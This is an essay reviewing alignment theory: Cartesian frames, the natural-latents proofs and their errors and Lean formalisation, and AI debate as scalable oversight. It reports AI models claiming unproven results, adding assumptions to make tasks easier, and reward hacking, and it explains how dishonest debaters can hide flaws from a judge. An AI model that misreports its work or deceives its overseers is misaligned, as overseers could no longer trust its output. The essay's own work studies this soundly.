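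The rewrite also changed the content, as happened with infra-Bayesianism. The 2021 preprint was about inferring time, and it ended with a long speculative discussion of agents that are part of the world they reason about. For instance, it proposed that an agent "observes" an event only if the agent's choice cannot affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The 2024 paper defines structural time but has no counterpart to the two-bit inference, and it devotes only a few sentences to agents. If causality researchers adopt the new version, they will be adopting the part of the theory closest to their own work, and the part that motivated an alignment theorist may still need its own explanation.

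### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant had already published another theory, Cartesian frames, in a series of posts in 2020. It is about how to divide the world into an agent and its environment. For example, the agent can be a sports team, with the other team as part of its environment, or a single player, with the player's teammates in the environment too. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Each cell holds the possible world that results.

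The *Cartesian Frames* sequence has twelve posts on the theory, including one that gives eight equivalent definitions of what an agent can observe. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, quickly wrote an extended summary for it. He warned readers to expect a way of thinking about agency rather than, say, a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

The preprint *Cartesian Frames* (2021) states that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces", which mathematicians already study, usually with category theory. But the preprint uses its own name for them and explains them mostly as tables, with the category theory in an appendix. This probably suits decision theorists, who often draw decision problems as tables. Specialists in Chu spaces can go straight to the appendix.

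Readers did check the forum posts. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) discussed which events an agent controls, meaning events that one of its options guarantees and another prevents. He claimed that an agent that can choose which of two frames to play in controls exactly the events it could control in at least one of them. Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the paper on HOL that an outside reviewer had praised in 2016, replied with a counterexample. The claim fails, for example, if everything in one frame leads to world x and everything in the other leads to world y. The agent then controls nothing within either frame, but it controls whether x happens by choosing between the frames.

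One reader of the post on observation found that some of the eight definitions did not match the others when the agent had no options, and confirmed that adding an exception for this case fixed them. Another reader could not comment usefully on the proofs but understood parts of the definitions after looking up terms in earlier posts.

Overlooked cases like the agent with no options are common in ordinary mathematics too. In an exchange with Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalising almost any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. He added that most are easy to fix and that people usually don't publish the corrections.

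## Natural latents: a false proof found by readers and a true one that nobody wants to read

John Wentworth, who wrote "Call for Distillers", works with David Lorell on a mathematical theory of concepts. In August 2025 they published a proof, and about two months later two readers showed that it was wrong. By August 2026 Lorell had a correct proof that had been checked in Lean, but he declined to write it out for people.

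### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

An AI system and a person might predict the same observations equally well and still think about them in different terms. People would then struggle to tell the system what they value or to understand its internal representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model.

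They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X and Y. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which is one the agent infers and does not observe directly. The forum post *a visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red, so height and colour are related. The species is a latent variable that explains the relation. It is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

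- Mediation: for someone who knows the species, the height reveals nothing more about the colour.
- Redundancy: either the height or the colour alone is enough to identify the species.

Mediation ensures that the latent contains all the information X and Y share. Redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Fixing a value of Bob's latent makes X and Y independent, but Alice can still compute her latent from either one and get the same answer. Two independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single possible value for each value of Bob's.

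No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use X as his latent, because someone who knows X can learn nothing more about X from Y. The guarantee must cover that case, so X must determine Alice's latent. By the same reasoning, Y must determine it too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

The results also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The side that wins the first batch nearly always wins the second, so seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

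Alice and Bob must divide the world into X and Y in the same way and make the same predictions about them. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already pointed to a weakness in the translation claim when the agents' predictions match only approximately.

### Diagrams and mutual information

Wentworth and Lorell usually write their conditions as diagrams. If Λ is the latent, the diagram X ← Λ → Y means that the joint distribution factors as

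P(X, Y, Λ) = P(Λ) · P(X|Λ) · P(Y|Λ).

When this holds only approximately, they measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual distribution P to the factored one Q, which is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes. It measures how much worse Q predicts outcomes than P does when P is true.

The diagrams come from Bayesian networks, a standard tool, but Wentworth and Lorell add some conventions and terms of their own. A variable may appear twice in a diagram, and Λ ← X → Λ means that X determines Λ. They call a latent that satisfies redundancy a "redund", and their proofs use a "Frankenstein Rule" for stitching diagrams together and a "Dangly Bit Lemma" for adding a variable at the edge.

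Information theory already has a notation for all of this. I(X;Y|Λ) is the information that X and Y share once Λ is known, and H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once X is known. The errors in the diagrams are equal to these quantities:

| Condition | Diagram | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | X ← Λ → Y | I(X;Y ∣ Λ) |
| Stochastic redundancy | Y → X → Λ and X → Y → Λ | I(Λ;Y ∣ X) and I(Λ;X ∣ Y) |
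| Deterministic redundancy | Λ ← X → Λ and Λ ← Y → Λ | H(Λ ∣ X) and H(Λ ∣ Y) |

Redundancy has two versions because a latent may contain noise. If Alice records the species together with a private coin toss, nobody can work out her latent from the height. But the colour adds no information about it once the height is known, so her latent is still natural in the stochastic sense. The exact bias of a coin is a more realistic example. Two long batches of flips give nearly the same estimate, but neither is enough to determine the later digits of the bias.

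The visual guide explains the theory in terms of information and uses coloured grids instead of diagrams. This is closer to a pure change of notation than the rewrites of infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets, which also changed the content.

The deterministic version gives the cleaner translation theorem, but it seems to apply in fewer cases. In the post announcing *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper on the subject "mediocre", mainly because it used stochastic latents and every result needed a confusing caveat. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with errors at most a few times larger, so the choice between them would hardly matter. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

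### What reviewers found in 2023

The theory is part of a wider programme that Wentworth had been developing for several years. The programme's central idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the world can be summarised well. Wentworth presented it in a long series of forum posts, each adding a small piece.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separated the programme into nine claims and fully proved two of its theorems. The telephone theorem, one of the two, describes information passing along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. In the limit of a long chain, the information that remains is what each link passes on perfectly.

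The review found several gaps between such theorems and the hypothesis:

- Information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message and its plain text can contain the same information, but an AI whose concepts were encrypted versions of ours would be no easier to understand.
- The definitions depend on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. A physicist could equally describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and the shared information can then disappear.
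- The theorems are about infinite distances, while useful concepts work at finite ones. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it and to nobody in another galaxy.
- No theorem yet showed that different minds converge on the same concepts, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had called the second claim "basically proven", although his result did not address the size of the summaries. He later agreed that he had been overexcited.

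Chan and colleagues also criticised Wentworth's way of working. He gave intuitions and proof sketches, and in one post he said he was ignoring the subtleties and hoping a mathematician would clean them up. The reviewers were the first to formalise the two theorems fully, about a year and a half after the theorems appeared. While they were preparing the review, Wentworth told them that one of his other proof sketches was incorrect, that the proof of a further result had failed, and that he now thought this result was 80 percent likely to be false. Chan and colleagues argued that a vague claim is hard to refute because a critic must refute every reading of it, whereas one counterexample refutes a precise claim.

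The natural latents framework addressed one of these complaints. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced it, describes the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously". The framework still depends on the choice of variables, and it states this as an explicit assumption that Alice and Bob agree on X and Y.

Looking back, one of the reviewers thought the review was a good summary but was less sure it had been useful, because people now discussed the programme much less. The reviewer guessed that this was because Wentworth wrote less about it and no longer mentored junior researchers, and because other topics had become more exciting. Another reader kept returning to the review as the one post that made people understand the idea. The review may have explained the theory well, even as the theory was losing its audience for other reasons.

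### The lemma that failed

On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their conjecture in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. The proof relied on a lemma from another of their posts that month, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

The lemma starts with a latent Λ that satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions with an error of at most ε. Now look only at Y and draw a new value Λ′ at random from the probabilities that Y gives for Λ. X can add nothing to what Y reveals about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The lemma claimed that the other would still hold, with an error of at most 9ε. The proof had three steps:

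1. Replace Λ by a blank most of the time, keeping its real value with a small probability c. This multiplies all the errors by c. If the lemma failed anywhere, it would therefore also fail for some latent with arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence by its second-order approximation, which is twice the sum of (√P − √Q)². This is an ordinary squared distance, as in school geometry.
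3. Get from one end to the other by way of two intermediate distributions. Each of the three stages has length at most √ε, so the whole route is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

The mistake is in combining the first two steps. The approximation is accurate when Q/P is close to 1 for each outcome. Adding blanks makes the difference between two probabilities tiny but leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose P gives some value a 1 percent chance and Q gives it 0.01 percent. After a thousandfold reduction, the chances are 0.001 and 0.00001 percent, and the ratio is still 100. The true divergence is then about 2.2 times the approximation, or about 6.4 times if the ratio is a million, and further scaling never closes the gap.

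Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the flaw was not obviously fatal, because the third-order term they had neglected does go to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero just as fast, so the neglected part remains a fixed share of the total. They soon accepted this and said they were more than 80 percent sure that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

### A bound that breaks only in extreme cases

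Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. They had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, but the proof was announced just before they began. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they decided to study the proof instead and look for a better bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it.

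They needed a numerical search as well as reading to find the flaw. Gillen wrote that they had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They then ran the search, hoping for evidence of a tighter bound, and it returned a case in which the error grew more than tenfold. Gillen was convinced that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code. After that, they went back to the proof and found the bad step.

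Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numbers in their own search and had also put them down to numerical error. The reason is understandable, because nearly all the probability in these cases was on a single outcome, and ordinary computer arithmetic often goes wrong with such extreme numbers. Gillen and Harwood recalculated with software that keeps as many digits as the user asks for. (It turned out to have a bug of its own.)

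A simpler case than theirs shows what goes wrong. Over N days, two smoke alarms both ring on 10 days, only the second rings on 1 day, and neither rings on the rest. Let Λ record whether the first alarm rings.

- Someone who hears the first alarm knows Λ, so one redundancy error is zero.
- Someone who hears only the second alarm is unsure about Λ on the 11 days when it rings. Averaged over all N days, this error is about 4.8/N bits.

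When Λ is redrawn from the second alarm, it records a ring with probability 10/11 if that alarm rings and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that the first alarm is silent gives a recorded ring a chance of roughly 1 in N, but on the day when the second alarm rings alone, the chance is 10/11. The second alarm therefore still adds a lot of information about Λ on that day, and the average over all days is about (0.9 log₂ N + 1)/N bits.

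The new error is about twice the old one for a thousand days, four times for a million and 9.6 times for 10¹⁵. It passes the supposed limit of nine only at around 10¹⁴ days, but it keeps growing, so the lemma would fail with any other constant too. The lemma assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the combinations missing from this example a far smaller chance barely changes these numbers. Wentworth and Lorell likewise found that they could make the failure as severe as they liked by pushing Gillen and Harwood's example further.

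### Did the notation hide the mistake?

The statement of the lemma uses diagrams, but the faulty step uses ordinary symbols, with a Taylor expansion and a distance between distributions that statisticians know well. Gillen and Harwood had no trouble following it. Another reader said that the first step "feels like magic" and was suspicious of it, though everything else made sense to them. So at least one reader doubted roughly the right part of the proof, for reasons other than unfamiliar symbols.

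The mathematics was subtle, and the argument was too informal at the point where it failed. The post says the approximation is valid because the two distributions become close and the function is smooth, but it does not bound the terms it leaves out. A referee might well have asked for such a bound, and writing one would probably have exposed the problem. Chan and colleagues had argued for more precision on these grounds two years earlier.

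Information notation might still have made the lemma easier to test. The simplest latent is a copy of X, as in the alarm example. One of the errors is then zero and the other is H(X|Y), so the lemma becomes

I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9 · H(X|Y).

Someone used to such inequalities might have tried very rare events out of habit. This is a guess, and the people who found the mistake needed a computer search first.

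Two months is quick compared with the nearly five years it took for a fault in the 2015 shutdown proposal to appear in print. Gillen and Harwood had reason to read closely, since they wanted to improve the result. The precise bound also helped, because one number above nine was enough to show that something was wrong.

The September paper's theorems were unaffected, because they do not use the lemma. But Wentworth and Lorell had chosen the deterministic definition for that paper after they thought they had proved that it lost little generality, and they no longer had a proof of that.

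### A repair with a different measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a corrected lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and D is the KL divergence.

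No outcome can be more than twice as likely under P or Q as under M, so the huge ratios that broke the first proof cannot occur. The square root of this measure is also a true distance, so Lorell could add up the distances along the route without approximation. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the corrected lemma bounds the new error by (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both original errors equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same constant as in the failed version.

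The repair covered the lemma but did not restore the full theorem for KL divergence, and Lorell was unsure whether to change measures throughout the theory. One reader objected to using a symmetric measure, since KL divergence is supposed to treat the true distribution and the model differently. Another defended KL divergence as the natural choice for a theory about how minds compress and predict. A third had Claude write a program to look for counterexamples. The program found none, but the reader admitted to not having read the code.

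Harwood and Gillen meanwhile tried to prove the original conjecture. Two kinds of crude deterministic latent are always available. A constant has total error I(X;Y), and a copy of one variable has total error H(X|Y) or H(Y|X). The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these. A commenter showed that this approach fails in general. Let X and Y be random 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, while each of the crude ones has an error of k bits.

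In tens of hours of computer searches, they never found a case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They nearly proved this for two yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. They had no good leads on the general case, but thought an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

### The proof in Lean

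It took less than a year. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, after about a month of experiments with language models that wrote and formalised the argument. The theorem says that there is a constant C for which the following holds. For any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ]

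for every latent Λ. The left side adds up the errors of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side adds up those of Λ as a stochastic one. This is stronger than what Lorell had set out to prove.

The first version had C = 1771, and Lorell did not try to explain where the number came from. He also declined to give the proof in prose, joking that it was unfit even for impolite company, and said he had not gone through its details very carefully. He saw this as both a drawback and an attraction of using Lean.

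Readers used their own AI models to lower the constant. One reached 698, and a later version reached 96. A reader also found that no constant below 1.948 can work. Earlier searches had suggested 1.82 and 1.84, so they had again missed the worst cases. Finally, a reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number.

Lean made a practical difference to how much people could trust this work. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable for the same result, and the model claimed to have it. When the researcher insisted on a formal version, the model found and repaired flaws dozens of times. After another week, the researcher gave up, unable to tell how much of the result was valid.

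### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean could not check whether the theorem was the one Lorell meant to prove. A 2026 talk at the Topos Institute listed this problem first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalization. One reader of Lorell's announcement raised the same worry, and others had seen AI models add assumptions to make a task easier. Having a second model check the first only partly solves this problem. A commenter suggested that a model reading another's work might pick up the same tendencies, including a tendency to cheat.

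Another researcher had a better answer, based on a formal statement of the same conjecture that they had written before the announcement, without using AI. A short piece of additional code now derives that statement from Lorell's proof. The researcher also ran the result through comparator, a checker that is harder to fool than Lean's standard one. If the AI had quietly changed the problem, its theorem would be unlikely to imply an independently written statement. Both people could still have made the same mistake in formalizing the conjecture, but another reader inspected the definitions in Lorell's version, which are short and use mostly standard quantities, and found them correct.

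This danger arose in the follow-up work. The reader who extended the theorem to many observations had looked over the formal definitions and was happy with them, but later noticed that the proof covered a weaker condition than intended. It required all the observations but one to reveal the latent together, whereas the goal was for any single observation to reveal it. Lean reported no error because the weaker theorem was true. The reader then proved the intended version as well.

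The constant of 698 involved a smaller mismatch. Another reader asked Claude Opus 5 to look at the code, and it confirmed that the proof was valid but pointed out that the main theorem in the files still had 1771. The improved constant was in a different statement.

### Who will read it?

Lorell wants a simpler proof and hopes it will show why the problem was so hard. He is also trying to lower the constant to between 2 and 5. The two aims are related because a proof that gets near the best possible constant has to follow the problem's structure more closely. If the best constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on wasteful steps and reveals little about the problem.

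A much more famous result was received differently. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The refutation also came with a Lean proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Many results in complexity theory had assumed the hypothesis, so a large number of specialists had a reason to understand at once why it was false.

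Few people have such a reason to study natural latents. One of the most active contributors to the Lean project wrote that the problem was a fun challenge but not particularly important to the wider programme. One of the two proofs may also be inherently harder to simplify than the other, so the comparison does not show that a larger audience would have produced a readable proof of Lorell's theorem.

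AI models can write readable mathematics on this subject. The same contributor had hoped for a cleaner theorem, in which the deterministic latent does at least as well on mediation as the stochastic one and only the redundancy error grows. Claude Opus 5 refuted it in a few lines. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of it with occasional errors. A stochastic latent can reveal X 1 percent of the time and otherwise stay blank. This removes 1 percent of the information that X and Y share, with 1 percent of the redundancy error of revealing X every time. A deterministic latent can't randomize in this way. If it is constant, it removes none of the shared information, and if it isn't, its redundancy error is at least 100 times that of the stochastic latent. Making the 1 percent chance smaller makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

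The contributor agreed that the cleaner theorem was false and began looking for a weaker version. The researcher who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it takes to understand the long proof, once someone reduces the constant to a small number.

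## Debate: alignment theory written in the language of complexity theory

The theory of debate is a useful comparison because Irving, Christiano and Amodei stated their problem in terms that theoretical computer scientists already used. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), they wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. Christiano and Amodei had both advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI's papers.

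In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the last point in dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

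### One disputed step in a million

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation of 1,048,576 steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice states what the computer's memory holds halfway through. If that is wrong, she has made a false claim about the first half. If it is right but her final result is wrong, her false claim is about the second half. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice states the memory at its midpoint, and they repeat this. The disputed stretch shrinks to 524,288 steps, then 262,144, and after 20 halvings to a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice was honest throughout, that step is correct and Bob loses.

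The general theorem uses standard classes of problems. A judge working alone in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length) can solve the problems in P. If an AI supplies a solution for the judge to check, the two can solve the problems in NP. More rounds of reply let them solve more problems, and a polynomial number of rounds reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long and relies on a theorem in a textbook by Michael Sipser.

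The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the connection to complexity theory an analogy and listed both assumptions as gaps. They also noted that halving fails for a simulation with random noise, because Alice could choose noise that makes every step plausible but the final result extremely improbable.

### Earlier work on arguing before a referee

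Complexity theorists had studied such contests for decades. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer analysed computations with alternating moves in 1981. Feige and Kilian studied two unlimited provers competing before an efficient referee in 1997. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum used a similar model for checking work delegated to untrusted servers. Irving and colleagues cited only Sipser for their theorem.

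Later papers on debate filled most of this gap. The 2023 sequel cites Feige and Kilian, and the 2025 one adds the other two. But the 2023 paper does not cite a 1995 paper by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor on "probabilistically checkable debate systems". *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026), from the older line of research, does cite it. Using a field's standard language evidently doesn't ensure that authors know its literature, though it makes overlap with earlier work easier to notice.

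Debate is still useful despite the older results. Adi Shamir had proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any truth in PSPACE, but his method needs a precise description of the computation, and nobody can write out the code for human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that Shamir's theorem becomes false when the computation can consult an oracle, a black box whose answers the verifier can request but whose workings it cannot see. Debate avoids this problem by making two provers compete.

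### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Experiments in which people debated physics questions revealed the most serious weakness. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice claims that it has no factors, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither range contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to choose the right range at every split he would have to factor the number. If there is one flaw and he guesses at each of 20 splits, he will find it about once in a million debates.

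The physics arguments were harder to recognise as tricks. A dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a supporting claim that had about an even chance of being true even if the answer was wrong. After enough rounds, the debater was either defending a true claim or had several false ones to build on. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge could not tell them from dishonest ones.

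The 2018 theorem is still correct, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general difficulty years earlier. Their contribution was to show that it often arises in ordinary language, which nobody could have learned by checking the proof.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an unlimited opponent. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all 1,048,576 steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows like T log T, while the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The theorem assumes that the AI can write out a complete argument in which a person could check each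 step. Writing out the whole argument avoids obfuscation but gives up the main attraction of the halving game, where most of the argument never has to be written down.

The main theorem allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and estimates that three quarters of raters would find a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks real raters and compares the result with Alice's estimate. Tiny errors in a million such estimates could add up, so the theorem assumes that if every such probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The honest side then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate raises its chances. The number of human judgements grows like K² and does not depend on T. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million judgements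 to settle one disputed step.

### What Irving checked in Lean

Irving formalised this theorem in Lean and announced the work in November 2023. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), he called the theorem "fairly simple" and said he had formalised it mainly to learn the latest version of Lean.

According to the project's README, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code proves that the protocol gives the right answer often enough, and it counts each player's queries to the oracle but not memory or any other running time. The code also assumes a trusted source of random numbers, so Lean did not check the part of the paper's protocol in which the debaters generate these numbers jointly so that neither can rig them.

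Irving reported no mistake in the theorem, but formalizing it did refine the result. The formal proof has different constants, and the paper advises readers to trust those when in doubt. The formal proof also needs the bound K only for the input under debate, whereas the paper assumes it for every possible input.

Unlike the AI-written proof about natural latents, this one had a prose version to read first. Irving wrote the code himself, and Eric Wieser, an experienced Lean user, reviewed it. The definition of the protocol takes about twenty lines. Even so, when Irving announced the result to mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving replied within a minute that they were probabilities of success and admitted his wording was lazy. Buzzard may have been joking, but standard terms in complexity theory are still jargon to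 other mathematicians.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to breaking arguments into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns more if his probability is badly wrong.

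Alice gains little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point.

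But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If a correct argument needs all ten of its independent steps, giving each a 90 percent chance leaves the conclusion with only a 35 percent chance. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must change the probability of the conclusion even less. An argument with many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent.

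If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her a minimum payoff against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob can limit her average payoff to roughly what her correct answers earn, even if her arguments are unstable. He needs more compute than she does, by a factor that grows like 2^(2q) for q subclaims and is about a million when q is 10.

In a comment on the paper's announcement on the Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the formalisation but did not think the paper should much change people's view of the problem. Barnes argued that rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated had always been possible. The difficulty was to avoid also rejecting honest arguments that were long and fragile, and the new protocol still rejects them.

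### A new definition with an old name

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues, showed in October 2026 that this notion of stability is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used to study how many queries an algorithm must make.

Suppose Alice says a claim is true because most of 99 published papers support it, and she puts the number at 66. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. Had she said that 50 papers supported the claim, being wrong about just one might have been enough to change the majority, and his chance could be only one in 50. The sensitivity ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Li and colleagues let Bob win at once if ρ is too high.

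When the debate goes d levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, whereas a full search would cover 99³ = 970,299 papers. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average as in the 2025 theorem. Honest play is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ queries.

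The established definition helped here because it already had a dual form, which directly gives Bob the probabilities for picking subclaims. However, the people who made the connection were already involved in the project. Brown-Cohen is one of the four authors, and a later citation lists the other three as co-authors of the 2025 paper.

### Complexity theorists join in

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked with the complexity theorists Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy. They asked how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate. If a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For 1,048,576 gates, Bob names a faulty gate in 20 bits, and the judge reads three more to see Alice's values for its output and two inputs. Conversely, if someone proved that an explicit problem with n input bits needs log₂ n + 6 bits,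 it would follow that the problem needs at least 8n gates. The best known bound of this kind is about 5n, so complexity theorists have a reason to study debate even if they don't care about AI safety. (Standard notation does not prevent slips. One sentence says that the verifier knows the input and the debaters don't, although the protocols need the debaters to know it.)

Others have tried to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that one prover is enough if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction of human judgements are wrong. Kalai helped create the theory of delegated computation that inspired doubly-efficient debate. Three months after *How to Avoid Debate*, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) made its protocols more efficient.

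In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a verifier could check an answer based on secret data without learning the data. For example, a drug company might want to prove that a molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. They proved that this is impossible in general, then extended the result to debate by letting the verifier play the honest opponent itself. AI wrote the first draft of that extension, and they revised and checked it. Such results count as full uptake because they extend earlier theorems or prove limits on the same model.

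### Money for outside researchers

Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, also helped recruit people from other fields. The institute's alignment team planned to "dramatically scale up" research on debate, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund with government, industry and philanthropic backers. Its call for proposals, reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, listed priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, with computational complexity theory second. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

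The initial budget was £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. By March 2026 the project had awarded £27 million to 60 teams in eight countries (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

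It is too early to credit the project with many theorems. Li and colleagues acknowledge a US National Science Foundation institute and a Coefficient Giving grant held by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Chiesa and colleagues thank the Ethereum Foundation and a British research agency that belongs to the project's coalition, but not the project. Irving has launched an alignment organisation, now called Resolution, and announced a $160 million grant to it from Coefficient Giving.

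### Advantages other than notation

Debate had powerful supporters from the start. The 2018 paper came from OpenAI, and its successors came largely from Google DeepMind and a government institute. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said a collaborator at Anthropic had helped shape his own research on debates between AI systems.

Debate also gives experimenters a procedure they can implement and test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Its experiments measured whether final answers to mathematical problems were correct, and it warns that debate may work less well where no objective answer exists. Finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism do not lead as directly to comparable experiments.

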